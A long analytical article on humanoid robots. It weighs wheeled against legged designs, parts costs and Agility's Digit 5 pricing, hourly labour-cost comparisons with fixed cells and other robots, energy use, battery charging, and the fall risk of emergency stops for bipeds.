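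Gartner advises most companies to buy "polyfunctional" robots, which do several jobs without imitating the human body. Its example has wheels and a telescopic arm, and can move boxes, pick cases, scan stock and carry out inspections. Gartner says humanoids cost several times as much as such machines and deliver less throughput and uptime, but it published no figures to support this. It recommends humanoids only for companies with a high tolerance for risk, and advises every company to run a pilot first. In June Gartner named polyfunctional robots among its eight top supply chain technology trends for the year.

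Gartner's forecast may be compatible with IDC's forecast of 750,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. Gartner counts companies, and a single carmaker could buy thousands of robots. It also leaves out homes, laboratories and entertainment. And Gartner's definition of a humanoid includes legs, so a robot with two arms and a wheeled base could be a humanoid to IDC and a polyfunctional robot to Gartner.

### Brooks's dilemma

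Brooks has a more basic objection. Robots are given a human shape so that they can work in places built for people. If people are there too, the robot has to be safe right beside them, and Brooks argues that full-size walking robots are not, because they can fall. If no people are there, a special machine could do the job in the dark instead.

A commenter who appears to work for Agility replied under the essay that factories already accept robots working in areas closed to people, so humanoids need no special treatment at first. The commenter also described a 24-month road map to a robot safe enough to work outside those areas. Brooks was unimpressed by the timetable. The reply also does not resolve the second half of the dilemma, because purpose-built machines have the fewest disadvantages in closed areas.

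The second half of the dilemma has a better answer. A special machine has to be designed, installed and paid for, and the job may not last long enough to justify it. A plant could also have people work at a bench by day and a robot use it by night, which keeps them apart without rebuilding anything. The choice therefore depends on costs and will vary from site to site. The first half is much harder to avoid in homes and care work, because people are always there and a carer has to touch them.

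Brooks also has money at stake. He co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled carts that work alongside people in warehouses, and he writes that investors have asked why the company bothers with wheels when humanoids are about to take over. Fernholz's New York Times profile, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, which Robust.AI reposted, also reports that Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher, disagrees with the essay.

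Brooks's earlier company, Rethink Robotics, itself made robots with humanlike upper bodies, though without legs. It delivered thousands of these robots, called Baxter and Sawyer, between 2012 and 2018. Brooks reports that one Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, when it was shut down in late 2025. But the company never caught on with industry. Observers told Fernholz that the mechanisms that made its robots safe also made them imprecise, while Brooks blames a design too unlike what buyers knew. Either way, today's makers of wheeled humanoids can't count on success just because they have left off the legs.

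### The wheeled humanoid

The wheeled humanoid is a compromise between legged humanoids and purpose-built machines. It has two arms at human height, so it can use the same benches and shelves as a person. Using wheels avoids the cost and difficulty of walking, but the robot can't climb stairs.

Chinese manufacturers were already choosing wheeled robots over legged ones in 2025 because they were cheaper, used less energy and carried more, according to *Chinese Factories Opt For Wheels Over Legs* (Peng, 2025), a report for the business news service Yicai. Liu Changwen, an executive at the industrial robot company Step Electric, said a consensus was forming that two-legged robots don't suit factories. Puzhi Robotics, a joint venture of AgiBot, had shipped 200 robots, 60% of them wheeled. The wheeled models cost 400,000 to 450,000 yuan, and the legged ones cost roughly a quarter to a third more,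 at 500,000 to 600,000. Puzhi's customers mostly used the wheeled robots in factories and the legged ones for exhibition tours and demonstrations.

In the first half of 2026, companies worldwide launched 44 wheeled humanoids, 41 two-legged ones, and six that combined wheels with legs or took other forms, according to industry figures in *具身智能的“形态之争”* (李, 2026). This was the first time wheeled models had led. The figures count models launched, not units sold. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July, 李 found that wheeled humanoids were doing most of the carrying and sorting, while two-legged robots still dominated the dancing and fighting clips on social media.

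The makers' reasons differ:

| Maker | Wheeled robot | Reason for wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | GRW, lifts 16 kg with both arms | Easier to put to work now, at a more controllable cost; legs have more potential for general use |
| Spirit AI | Moz1 and Moz2 | Mature parts and control software that several products can share |
| Galbot | S1, lifts 50 kg with both arms | The AI model matters most, and the task should decide the body |
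| Genesis AI | Eno, with a folding tower for a body | Human capability matters more than human appearance |

Fourier also sells legged robots and presents the GRW as an addition to them, so its preference for wheels in the near term is more persuasive than RoboForce's. Genesis AI goes furthest from the human shape. Its *Meet Eno* (2026) describes a stack of jointed panels that changes height as the robot works and folds down for storage. In America, the delivery-robot company Robot.com has launched R-noid, a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes (Popa, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*, 2026).

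Some buyers agree. Xu Xiaoshun, who runs intelligent equipment technology at SAIC-GM's powertrain business, worries that heavy robots will topple over and recommends that factories start with wheeled humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun* (2026). But Xu calls them a transition, so legged robots could still follow.

Youibot, which makes mobile robots for factories, announced 4,000 initial orders for a wheeled model whose standard version costs 299,000 yuan (about $44,000). These are orders of intent, and customers can still change their minds, so the orders are hard to judge.

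Jiang Lei, chief scientist at a Chinese national humanoid robot centre, expects legs to beat wheels in the end. Jiang told Yicai that wheeled robots can position themselves only to within centimetres, while industrial work needs millimetres or less, and that a wheeled base can't provide a perfectly stable reference point. The criticism is fair, but a robot that constantly shifts its weight to stay upright has the same problem. 李 makes the opposite argument, that small errors in gait or balance disturb the arms. Jiang's prediction depends on software that can coordinate the whole body and cancel out those errors as the robot works.

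### What "humanoid" may come to mean

Brooks predicted in September 2025 that there would be plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but that they wouldn't look like people or today's robots. He expects wheels to replace their feet, first two and then perhaps more. He also expects some to have one arm and others three, many to have two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and some to have eyes in their hands. He thinks people will still call them all humanoids, just as "flying car" came to mean an electric helicopter that can't drive on a road.

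The industry's own count of new humanoids already includes more wheeled models than legged ones. Fourier's GRW can swap its hands for grippers or suction cups. In November 2026 Boston Dynamics tested wheels on Atlas, which rolled over flat ground and used its legs for obstacles, according to Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026). The product version of Atlas already has bowed legs, a round, lamp-like head and joints that rotate fully, according to itcanthink's *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?* A Chinese "centaur" robot with four wheels and six limbs can lift 210 kilograms. Łysoń's *Chiny kręcą, ale i tak imponują* (2026) uses it to argue that the industry confuses human versatility with the need to copy human anatomy.

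Other companies are doing the opposite. Figure designed its latest robot, Figure 03, to resemble a person closely. Brooks also predicts that today's humanoids will be "long gone", but their rising sales don't support that yet. His claim about the name is hard to test because almost any successful robot with an arm would fit it. But if people keep applying the word "humanoid" to more kinds of robot, banks' forecasts of how many humanoids will be sold could prove right even if hardly any of them walk.

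### Rare jobs, stairs and scale

The most convincing reply to the critics concerns jobs that people do because a special machine would not repay its cost. A factory may need someone to clear a jam twice a day, move a pallet of odd parts on Tuesdays and change a filter once a month. Figure's chief executive, whom Brooks quotes, describes the choice as either millions of kinds of robot or one humanoid that does millions of tasks.

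That choice leaves out the machines in between. A wheeled humanoid could do the same odd jobs on a flat floor, and so could a mobile manipulator with a few interchangeable tools. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Fernholz that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. That is plausible, and it supports Agility's case against Brooks. But it supports the case for wheeled robots just as much, because a robot that can pay for itself by doing a limited range of jobs has less need of a complete human body.

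Stairs, thresholds, rubble and narrow gaps all limit wheeled robots. Narrow gaps are a problem because a wheeled robot needs a wide or heavy base to avoid tipping when it holds a load away from its body. If a robot of mass M has its weight centred on a base of half-width b and holds a load m at a distance r from the centre, it tips over when m(r − b) is greater than Mb. A 100-kilogram robot holding a load 80 centimetres from its centre could support 60 kilograms on a base 60 centimetres wide, but only about 33 kilograms on a base 40 centimetres wide, before any allowance for braking or bumps. A legged robot can take a step or lean back to counter the load.

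How much this matters depends on how often the robot encounters such places. A warehouse with one staircase can use the goods lift or keep a robot on each floor. For inspection rounds that mix roads with rough ground, some makers put wheels on the ends of legs. Homes combine these obstacles, and so far neither design copes with them. Brooks (2026) says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory has yet shown a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow paths between furniture. He points out that iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he has both unusual experience of the problem and an interest in it.

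Supporters who compare humanoids with smartphones expect mass production to make even an over-equipped robot the cheaper choice. But an unused feature on a phone adds little cost and almost no weight, while an unused motor still contains copper and magnets, and the other motors have to carry it.

Prices partly support the case for wheels. Puzhi sells both kinds of robot, and its legged models cost more. Unitree's cheapest legged humanoids cost less than a quarter as much as Youibot's wheeled robot, but they are too weak for most work. Wheeled humanoids would also get most of the savings from mass production, because they can use the same arms, hands, cameras and computers as legged ones. Galbot says its AI model can already run on wheeled, two-legged and four-legged robots. If that works well in practice, a maker could produce one upper body in large numbers and offer legs as an option.

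## What an hour of humanoid work costs

A warehouse manager choosing between legs, wheels and a fixed arm needs to know what an hour of work from each would cost. Outsiders could mostly only guess the cost for American humanoids until September 2026, when Agility's merger partner filed a Form S-4 with the US securities regulator. The filing gives Agility's own illustrative prices, parts costs and service costs for Digit 5. The robot has yet to go on sale, so these figures are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic.

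### The bill of materials

The bill of materials is the total cost of a robot's parts, excluding assembly, development, deployment and service. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts it at roughly $30,000 to $150,000 for a typical humanoid today. Actuators make up 40% to 60% of that, sensors 10% to 20%, computing 10% to 15%, and the frame and battery 5% to 10% each. The usual long-term target is less than $20,000.

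Agility's robots are at the expensive end. Its finance chief, Jennifer Hunter, gave a figure of $125,000 for the current model, Digit 4 (Demaitre, 2026, *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*). The venture investor Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, analyzes the company's S-4 merger filing and finds a figure of about $150,000 for Digit 5 at launch. Agility expects that figure to halve once it builds 1,000 robots a year.

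| Robot | Bill of materials | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical humanoid, 2026 | $30,000 to $150,000 | McKinsey |
| Pilot-stage humanoid | $90,000 to $100,000 | Bank of America Institute |
| Chinese-built humanoid, 2025 | $35,000 | Bank of America Institute |
| Chinese-built humanoid, 2030 | under $17,000 | Bank of America Institute |
| Digit 4 | $125,000 | Demaitre |
| Digit 5 at launch | $150,000 | Sankar |
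| Digit 5 at 1,000 a year | $75,000 | Sankar |
| Digit 5 at 10,000 a year | $30,000 | Sankar |
| Full-size humanoid, 2035 | $11,000 | Roland Berger |
| Small humanoid, 2035 | $3,900 | Roland Berger |

Much of the spread comes from comparing different robots in different years. Roland Berger's $11,000 assumes the huge production volumes of its optimistic scenario. The consultancy says actuators and other critical parts still need to become 50% to 90% cheaper. Cutting the cost of every part of Digit 5 by 90% would still leave a bill of $15,000, so reaching the 2035 figure would also require a simpler design.

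The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA built a part-by-part cost model for low-cost, mid-range and high-end humanoids. It identifies flexible hands as the biggest bottleneck and finds that today's actuators, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industry's requirements for toughness and service life, so a robot with low parts costs may still be expensive to repair.

### What hands and legs add

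Bank of America expects hands to make up 19% of a humanoid's parts cost in 2030, or about $3,200 of $17,000. Roland Berger forecasts 13% in 2035, or $1,400 of $11,000. According to McKinsey, Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands, so most of its motors are in the hands, though those motors are small.

Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands wear out in less than a year of volume use. If that were still true in 2035, a robot would need at least five sets over five years. At $1,400 a set, they would cost at least $7,000, more than the $4,000 Roland Berger allows for all the actuators in the body. A robot that only moves totes can avoid most of this expense by using simple grippers.

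None of these estimates separates the cost of the legs from that of the arms, but the number of joints in Optimus allows a rough calculation. A humanoid leg usually has six powered joints, so two legs would account for 12 of the 28 body actuators. If all 28 cost the same, the leg actuators would come to about $1,700 of Roland Berger's bill and $3,700 of Bank of America's bill for 2030. The real figures are probably higher, because leg motors carry the robot's whole weight. Replacing the legs with a wheeled base wouldn't save the full amount, because the base also costs money.

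Puzhi's prices give a second estimate of the extra cost of legs. Its legged models cost roughly $15,000 to $22,000 more than its wheeled ones, or 75 cents to $1.10 an hour over five years of two-shift work (20,000 hours). For a robot with Digit 5's parts bill, the leg actuators would cost $26,000 to $39,000, based on McKinsey's actuator share and the 12-in-28 ratio. That is still less than $2 an hour, so the price of the legs alone is unlikely to decide the choice between legs and wheels. For cost to decide it, energy use, falls and safety arrangements would have to add much more.

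### Parts that resist mass production

Parts shared with phones and electric cars, such as cameras, batteries and ordinary motors, will get cheaper whether or not anyone buys humanoids. McKinsey identifies several other parts that lack a comparable market.

One is the strain-wave gearbox. Light gearing suits legs that have to absorb shocks, but many humanoid joints need a high gear ratio in a small space. In a strain-wave gearbox, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth on its outer surface. The plug bends the cup into an oval, so its teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two points. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so with a 200-tooth cup the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. The cup has to flex constantly without cracking, and the teeth must mesh with almost no play. Factories need special tools and measuring equipment for this, and customers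 take a long time to approve a new supplier. McKinsey names only a few makers, including Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and the newer Chinese firm Leaderdrive. Cycloidal gearboxes are easier to make in volume, but Roland Berger thinks the designs for humanoids need another one to three years to mature.

Planetary roller screws have even fewer suppliers. They turn a motor's rotation into a straight push that can bend a robot's knee, with threaded rollers around a central screw sharing the load. Machine-tool makers buy the simpler ball screw in large numbers, but few industries need the roller type, so lead times are long and there are few substitutes.

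Strong, compact motors need neodymium magnets, and China controls most of the supply, with about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining. Changes to its export licences have already unsettled the market, and Elon Musk has said that magnet supply affected production of Optimus.

A six-axis force sensor, typically fitted at the wrist or ankle, measures force along three axes and twisting around them. Its maker has to calibrate it against known loads, with little automation, and carmakers and phone makers buy almost none of these sensors, so their orders don't pay for a bigger calibration line. Touch sensors come mostly from start-ups and research-driven companies, which haven't settled on a standard design.

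Many makers design their own actuators because suppliers are still reluctant to build dedicated lines, so each maker pays alone for the engineering and factory overhead. McKinsey sees some change, citing a large car-parts supplier that signed three humanoid actuator partnerships in five months.

Chinese builders have an advantage because much of the electric-car supply chain is in China. Agility, by contrast, buys about 75% of Digit's parts in the United States. Chinese builders also have more public money behind them. *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that state-directed funds have supplied about half of the capital invested in Chinese robotics and embodied AI since 2025. The money has gone to dozens of competitors throughout the supply chain, and their competition pushes prices down.

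The gap between $35,000 for a Chinese build and $150,000 for Digit 5 exaggerates China's cost advantage because many Chinese humanoids are much smaller or weaker than Digit 5.

### What Agility plans to charge

Customers can rent or buy Digit 5. Renting, under a robots-as-a-service contract, costs $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus a deployment fee of about $25,000. This comes to $535,000 over the five-year life that Agility assumes for the robot. Buying costs about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which comes to $400,000 over the same five years.

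Sankar found that an unnamed investor in Agility had ordered five robots for $1.05 million, or $210,000 each. This is only a little evidence that somebody will pay such a price, because an investor, unlike an ordinary customer, has a stake in the company's success.

A buyer pays $195,000 more than a subscriber at the start and $66,000 less each year, so buying becomes cheaper after about three years. Over five years the subscriber pays $135,000 more, which is like borrowing the purchase price at more than 20% a year. In return, the subscriber can hand back a disappointing robot when the contract ends.

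Agility pays for a robot's parts once and collects the subscription fee every year, so a yearly fee below the parts cost does not by itself show that it loses money on each robot. Black nevertheless compares a yearly fee of about $100,000 with the $125,000 of parts in Digit 4 and calls it a mismatch that will have to be resolved. Sankar's calculation uses the higher parts cost of Digit 5, $150,000. Servicing costs Agility about $15,000 a year, or $1,250 a month, which leaves $7,250 of the monthly fee, enough to repay the parts in 21 months. Repayment would take ten months if the parts cost $75,000 and four months if they cost $30,000.

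Over five years, Agility would collect $535,000 per robot and spend $150,000 on parts, $15,000 on delivery and installation and $75,000 on service. The remaining $295,000, or $59,000 a year, has to pay for assembly, the factory, research and everything else. Agility would therefore need about 2,400 robots on subscription to cover an annual loss as large as the $140 million it lost in 2025.

The calculation also depends on the robot lasting five years. If it is obsolete after three, the surplus shrinks to $121,000. In 2025, Agility wrote down $2.8 million of assets in a category made up mostly of robots at customer sites. Sankar suspects that the company was retiring older models early, although the filing does not name the assets.

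Subscriptions also require the manufacturer to spend a lot of cash up front. Agility's main order, worth more than $300 million, is a three-year contract for 1,000 robots from one customer. The order depends on Agility meeting milestones, and the customer's identity is undisclosed, according to the technology news site GeekWire. The customer also receives warrants, or rights to buy Agility shares, as the robots go into service, and Agility must subtract the warrants' value from its reported sales. At launch costs, Agility has to buy $150 million of parts to fill the order, about a third of what it raised by going public.

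Agility could borrow most of this money. Sankar calculates that a three-year loan of $120,000 per robot at 12% interest would cost about $3,986 a month, leaving Agility $3,264 a month after servicing the robot. Specialist lenders finance equipment for young hardware companies, but Agility had not used them by the time of the filing.

Agility projects about 800 Digit 5 robots in operation in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. If robots last five years, the 25,000 running in 2035 must have been built over the previous five years, at an average of 5,000 a year. Agility expects parts to cost $30,000 at twice that volume, so on its own projections, parts are unlikely to reach that cost much before 2035.

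Cheaper parts might not lower the subscription fee. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst has said the company wants to charge "an amount comparable to the cost of human labor", according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). A fee tied to wages would fall only if competitors forced it down.

### From a yearly fee to an hourly cost

Employers pay people by the hour, so a fair comparison needs the cost of enough robot time to do what a person does in an hour:

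**Cost per human-equivalent hour = yearly cost ÷ (scheduled hours × share of time working × speed relative to a person)**

Scheduled hours are the hours in a year when the operator wants the robot to work. The share of time working accounts for time lost to charging, faults and waiting for totes. Speed should be measured relative to a person's average over a paid shift, including breaks, which makes the robot's relative speed somewhat higher.

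The subscription costs $107,000 a year if the deployment fee is spread over five years.

| Scheduled hours a year | Share of time working | Speed relative to a person | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | 100% | 100% | $53.50 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | 100% | 100% | $26.75 |
| 7,000 (20 hours a day, 350 days) | 100% | 100% | $15.29 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 70% | $38.21 |
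| 4,000 | 85% | 70% | $44.96 |

In *Here's what it could cost to hire a Digit humanoid*, Crowe (2024) reports that Peggy Johnson, then Agility's chief executive, compared Digit with a worker costing $30 an hour, including benefits and other overheads. To match that cost, a robot working a single shift would have to work 78% faster than a person. A robot scheduled for 4,000 hours needs to achieve 89% of a person's output, and one scheduled for 7,000 hours needs only 51%.

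The $30 benchmark is fairly favourable to the robot. Sankar takes the US median wage for hand labourers and material movers, $18.38 an hour, and adds benefits or a staffing agency's markup to get $24 to $28. If a worker costs $26 an hour, a Digit working two full shifts would have to be slightly faster than a person to break even.

Johnson also said in 2024 that Agility was aiming for a payback of less than two years. To do that at the purchase price in the S-4, a customer would need to replace almost 4,900 hours a year of labour at $30 an hour, which is the work of nearly two and a half full-time employees.

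Charging time can matter as much as speed. Crowe reported that in 2024 Agility's customers had two units working while a third charged. At that ratio, a two-shift operation would cost about $40 an hour at today's subscription price. The fast recharge promised for Digit 5 would remove most of the added cost.

Supervision is another easily overlooked cost. An attendant who earns $30 an hour and looks after five robots adds $6 per robot to each scheduled hour, which raises the two-shift figure from $26.75 to $32.75. The monthly fee also stays the same when there is less work, so a warehouse that runs two shifts before Christmas and one in February pays $8,500 in both months.

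### How others get $2 or $35

*Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) compares estimates that differ by a factor of more than 17. The lowest, Roland Berger's $2, covers energy, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance, but not the price of the robot.

Leaving out the robot's price explains only part of the difference. Roland Berger expects a robot to cost about $25,000 in 2035, which would add $1.25 an hour over 20,000 hours. Running costs explain more. Agility plans to charge buyers $36,000 a year for software and maintenance alone, or $9 an hour over two shifts. To get down to $2 an hour, the robot of 2035 would have to be much cheaper to maintain as well as cheaper to build.

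JPMorgan estimates that an hour of humanoid work costs $10 to $12. But it also estimates that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids, so by the formula above a human-equivalent hour costs $20 to $24. The estimates above $35 come from reports on early industrial deployments, where robots may work few hours and need a lot of supervision. A Digit on subscription would cost $35 per human-equivalent hour if it did as much work in a year as a person does in about 3,060 hours.

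Minevich bases his own calculation on the $400,000 total cost of buying a Digit, or $80,000 a year. That comes to $40 an hour for one shift and $20 for two, and the robot costs less than a worker paid $30 an hour once it works more than about 2,700 hours a year. With the subscription, the threshold rises to about 3,600 hours. Both thresholds apply only if the robot works as fast as a person. If it takes two robots to match one worker, as JPMorgan estimates, even a purchased Digit would have to run for more than 5,300 hours a year, or nearly 15 hours a day.

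Running a robot for more hours lowers the customer's hourly cost more than cheaper parts would. If the parts cost of Digit 5 fell from $150,000 to $30,000 and Agility passed on the whole saving, the subscription would drop by $24,000 a year, or 22%, and single-shift work would still cost $41.50 an hour. Adding a second shift halves the hourly cost without any change to the robot.

### A humanoid against a fixed cell

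A humanoid that costs less than a person may still cost more than a simpler machine. For moving totes onto a conveyor, the alternative is a purpose-built cell, which costs a lot to set up and little to run. Minevich uses $90,000 as the price of an industrial robot. This comparison assumes that the gripper, fence, conveyor changes and engineering cost another $160,000, and that the cell costs $15,000 a year to run, the same as Agility spends on servicing a Digit. It also assumes that the cell lasts five years and can do the work of three Digits, each working two shifts at human speed.

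After T years, the subscribed Digit has cost $25,000 + $102,000 × T, while the cell has cost $250,000 + $15,000 × T. The two totals are equal at about 2.6 years, so the cell is cheaper for any job that lasts longer.

| Work to be done over five years | Cost with Digits | Cost with cells | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steady job that keeps one Digit busy | $535,000 | $325,000 | Cell |
| The same job at three times the volume | $1,605,000 | $325,000 | Cell |
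| One job that changes every year, at $60,000 to rebuild the cell each time | $535,000 | $565,000 | Digit |
| Three small jobs that one Digit can share, each needing its own cell | $535,000 | $975,000 | Digit |

At three times the volume, the cell becomes cheaper after about seven months, because the site would need three Digits but still only one cell. But if the job changes often enough that the cell has to be rebuilt four times in five years, the Digit is cheaper, provided that each rebuild costs more than $52,500 and the Digit can learn each new version of the job at no extra cost.

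The Digit's advantage with three small jobs also depends on whether it can do all three. If a job disappeared after two years, the Digit would have an advantage of $229,000 to $280,000 over the cell, but only if it had other work to do afterwards. Without other work, a three-year contract like that of Agility's first big customer would require another year of fees, making the cell the better choice.

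The break-even point for the steady job depends heavily on the assumed set-up cost. It would come after 17 months if the complete cell cost $150,000, and after more than four years if it cost $400,000. Buying the Digit instead of subscribing lowers its five-year cost to $400,000, which is still $75,000 more than the five-year cost of the $250,000 cell.

A factory with several small jobs could also choose a mobile machine that costs less than a humanoid. Live in the Future gives a subscription price of $1,900 a month for a picking robot from Brightpick, so four would cost less than one Digit. It calculates that the Brightpick machine costs 3.5 cents per pick, compared with 53 cents per tote moved by a Digit-class humanoid and 60 cents for a person.

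That comparison is weak because picking an item and moving a tote are different jobs, and because the calculation assumes the Brightpick robot works every hour of the year. It also assumes that the humanoid moves 60 totes an hour and the person 45. At 45 totes an hour, the humanoid would cost 70 cents a tote, which is more than the person as well as the Brightpick robot. The Brightpick robot has a much larger margin for error, since each pick would still cost about 15 cents if it ran for only 2,000 hours a year.

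## What legs cost in energy, falls and safety

Leg motors add less than $2 to the cost of an hour of a humanoid's work, so their price alone is a weak argument against legs. But a two-legged robot uses power just to stay upright, needs more energy than a wheeled one to cross the same floor, and falls if its power fails. The risk of falling is probably the most serious of these drawbacks, because it largely determines whether the robot can work outside an enclosure.

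### How a biped stays up

A standing biped behaves like an upside-down pendulum. Suppose its centre of mass is at height h and horizontal position x, and the upward push of the ground is centred on a point p under its feet. The centre of mass then accelerates sideways at

**a = (g/h) × (x − p)**

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, an uncorrected lean of one centimetre grows to about 14 centimetres within a second. By then it is near or past the toes.

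The robot measures its posture and tilt with joint encoders and a motion sensor in the body, and force sensors in the soles show where its weight rests. If it leans slightly forward, the ankle motors press the toes down harder. This moves the point where the ground's push acts, called the zero-moment point, ahead of the centre of mass and pushes the body back. That point can't move outside the area the feet cover, so to correct a larger lean the robot has to swing its arms or hips, or take a step so that a foot lands where the push needs to be.

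Older controllers calculate the zero-moment point from a simplified model of the body. Brooks thinks the big companies have added reinforcement learning to that method, while Frey and colleagues describe controllers trained entirely in simulation. A learned controller takes in joint angles, speeds and tilt, and outputs a target angle for each joint. A faster motor controller then converts the difference between the target and actual angles into torque.

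All of this has to happen quickly. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, call for a robot to update its record of its posture at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body motion at least 50 times a second. Er Lei, whose centre led the drafting of the motion-control standard, says in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) that a humanoid with slower updates could barely move.

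A humanoid uses power even when it stands still. A motor holding a bent knee does no mechanical work, but it needs current to produce torque, and the current heats its windings. *X2-N* (2026) describes a 30.7-kilogram humanoid that can walk on its feet or roll on wheels. The robot drew 74 watts while standing, although its joints produced only 0.4 watts of mechanical power. The rest went to the computer, the electronics and holding the pose, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for them. An industrial arm can lock its brakes to hold a pose without using motor power.

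Posture also affects energy use. X2-N used 12 to 18 watts less when it rolled with straight knees instead of bent ones. *ECO* (2026) trained a small humanoid to use as little energy as possible, and the robot learned to walk with straighter knees without being told to. People save more energy through their tendons, which store some of it in one step and return it in the next.

### Energy per metre

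Engineers compare ways of getting around by their cost of transport:

**Cost of transport = power ÷ (weight × speed)**

Weight here is a force (mass times g), so the cost of transport has no units. A 65-kilogram robot with a cost of transport of 0.3 uses about 190 joules per metre. The cost of transport usually rises at low speeds, because the computer uses power however slowly the robot moves.

*LEVA* (Arnold, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) compares several load carriers with the team's own four-legged robot, which has a wheel at the end of each leg. Warehouse vehicles do best in this comparison. The robot X2-N allows a closer comparison of legs and wheels, because it can travel on either with the same body and computer.

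| Machine | How it moves | Cost of transport | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Matic 06 warehouse vehicle, with a 70 kg load | Wheels | 0.08 | Arnold and colleagues |
| LEVA | Wheels on four legs | 0.15 to 0.23 | Arnold and colleagues |
| Person at a comfortable pace | Two legs | about 0.3 | Textbook value |
| X2-N, knees straight | Wheels on two legs | 0.3 to 0.7 | *X2-N* |
| Barry, a load-carrying quadruped | Four legs | 0.7 | Arnold and colleagues |
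| X2-N | Two legs | 1.0 to 1.7 | *X2-N* |

These figures are good enough for a ranking but not for fine distinctions. The human value is based on energy from food, not a battery. The C-Matic value is an estimate from a data sheet. The power, mass and speed listed for Barry would give about 0.3, not 0.7. X2-N is a prototype, and a commercial humanoid could be more efficient.

At a commanded speed of one metre a second, X2-N's cost of transport was about five times higher on foot than on wheels. Much of that gap comes from the robot walking more slowly than commanded, which kept its electronics running for longer. Dividing the reported energy by the reported power shows that it took about 47 seconds to walk 16 metres and only 14 seconds to roll the same distance. Walking took 29% to 56% more power than rolling. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid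 Locomotion* (2026) deals with the problem of missed target speeds by comparing robots only at the speeds they actually reach.

A test of a four-legged robot supports the same conclusion. *WaveForward* (2026) tested a Unitree Go2 twice on the same campus route, once on its ordinary feet and once on unpowered casters. The robot used 91 watt-hours on feet and 41 on casters, a saving of 55%. The paper also claims an 89% cut in cost of transport, which doesn't fit with those totals.

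The extra electricity costs very little. Even with X2-N's widest gap, a 65-kilogram robot moving constantly at one metre a second would use about 850 watts more on legs than on wheels, which adds about 13 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The working time the robot loses to charging costs more.

### Batteries and the 40% claim

Digit 5 can work for 90 minutes before a nine-minute recharge, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). That is less than the usual two to four hours, but recharging gets the robot back to work much sooner. If it does no work while charging, it can work 91% of the time, or nearly 22 hours a day. This is consistent with Agility's target of more than 20 hours (Ticong, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, 2026). If charging falls within scheduled hours, it raises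 the hourly cost of a subscribed Digit working two shifts from $26.75 to about $29.40.

Frequent charging may also wear out batteries. A robot on this cycle for 4,000 hours a year would charge about 2,400 times annually, or 12,000 times over the five-year life that Agility assumes. Few lithium-ion batteries last that many charges if each is a full one, so owners will probably have to pay for replacements, directly or through a service fee. McKinsey notes that battery chemistries that last longer store less energy, while packs that store more are more likely to overheat.

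Wheeled machines can run much longer than legged ones. Arnold and colleagues list a runtime of about 23 hours for the C-Matic, a low warehouse vehicle, against 2.5 hours for Barry and 1.5 for LEVA, which both have legs. The lack of legs explains only part of the difference, because the C-Matic also has room for a large battery and has no arms to power.

Liu Changwen, the Step Electric executive who told Yicai that two-legged robots don't suit factories, also said these robots use 40% of their energy and 60% of their computing power to move their legs. Peng quotes these figures without any measurements, so they are best treated as an estimate by one executive, whose company sells industrial robots.

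X2-N's results make Liu's 40% believable for a robot that is always walking. When X2-N walked, 42% to 57% of its total power was on top of what it used standing. When it rolled with straight knees, that share was still 21% to 33%, so wheels would save only part of the 40%. They would save even less for a robot that spends most of its shift at a bench. The 60% for computing is harder to believe for robots with learned controllers, because the neural network that controls walking is hundreds of times smaller than the AI models that interpret scenes and instructions.

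### Why cutting the power is dangerous

In an emergency, someone can usually stop an industrial robot by pressing a red button, which cuts the power and makes brakes lock the joints. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. A fixed arm then stays where it is, and a wheeled cart comes to rest.

A biped with locked joints stands rigid on two small feet, possibly in mid-stride. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, conclude that designers must assume such a pose is unstable. Safety standards often require that a stop create no new hazards, but cutting power to a biped creates one because the robot can fall.

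Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of its humanoid robot Digit that fell over if it lost contact with its external safety controller. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors stay powered until Digit can stop without toppling.

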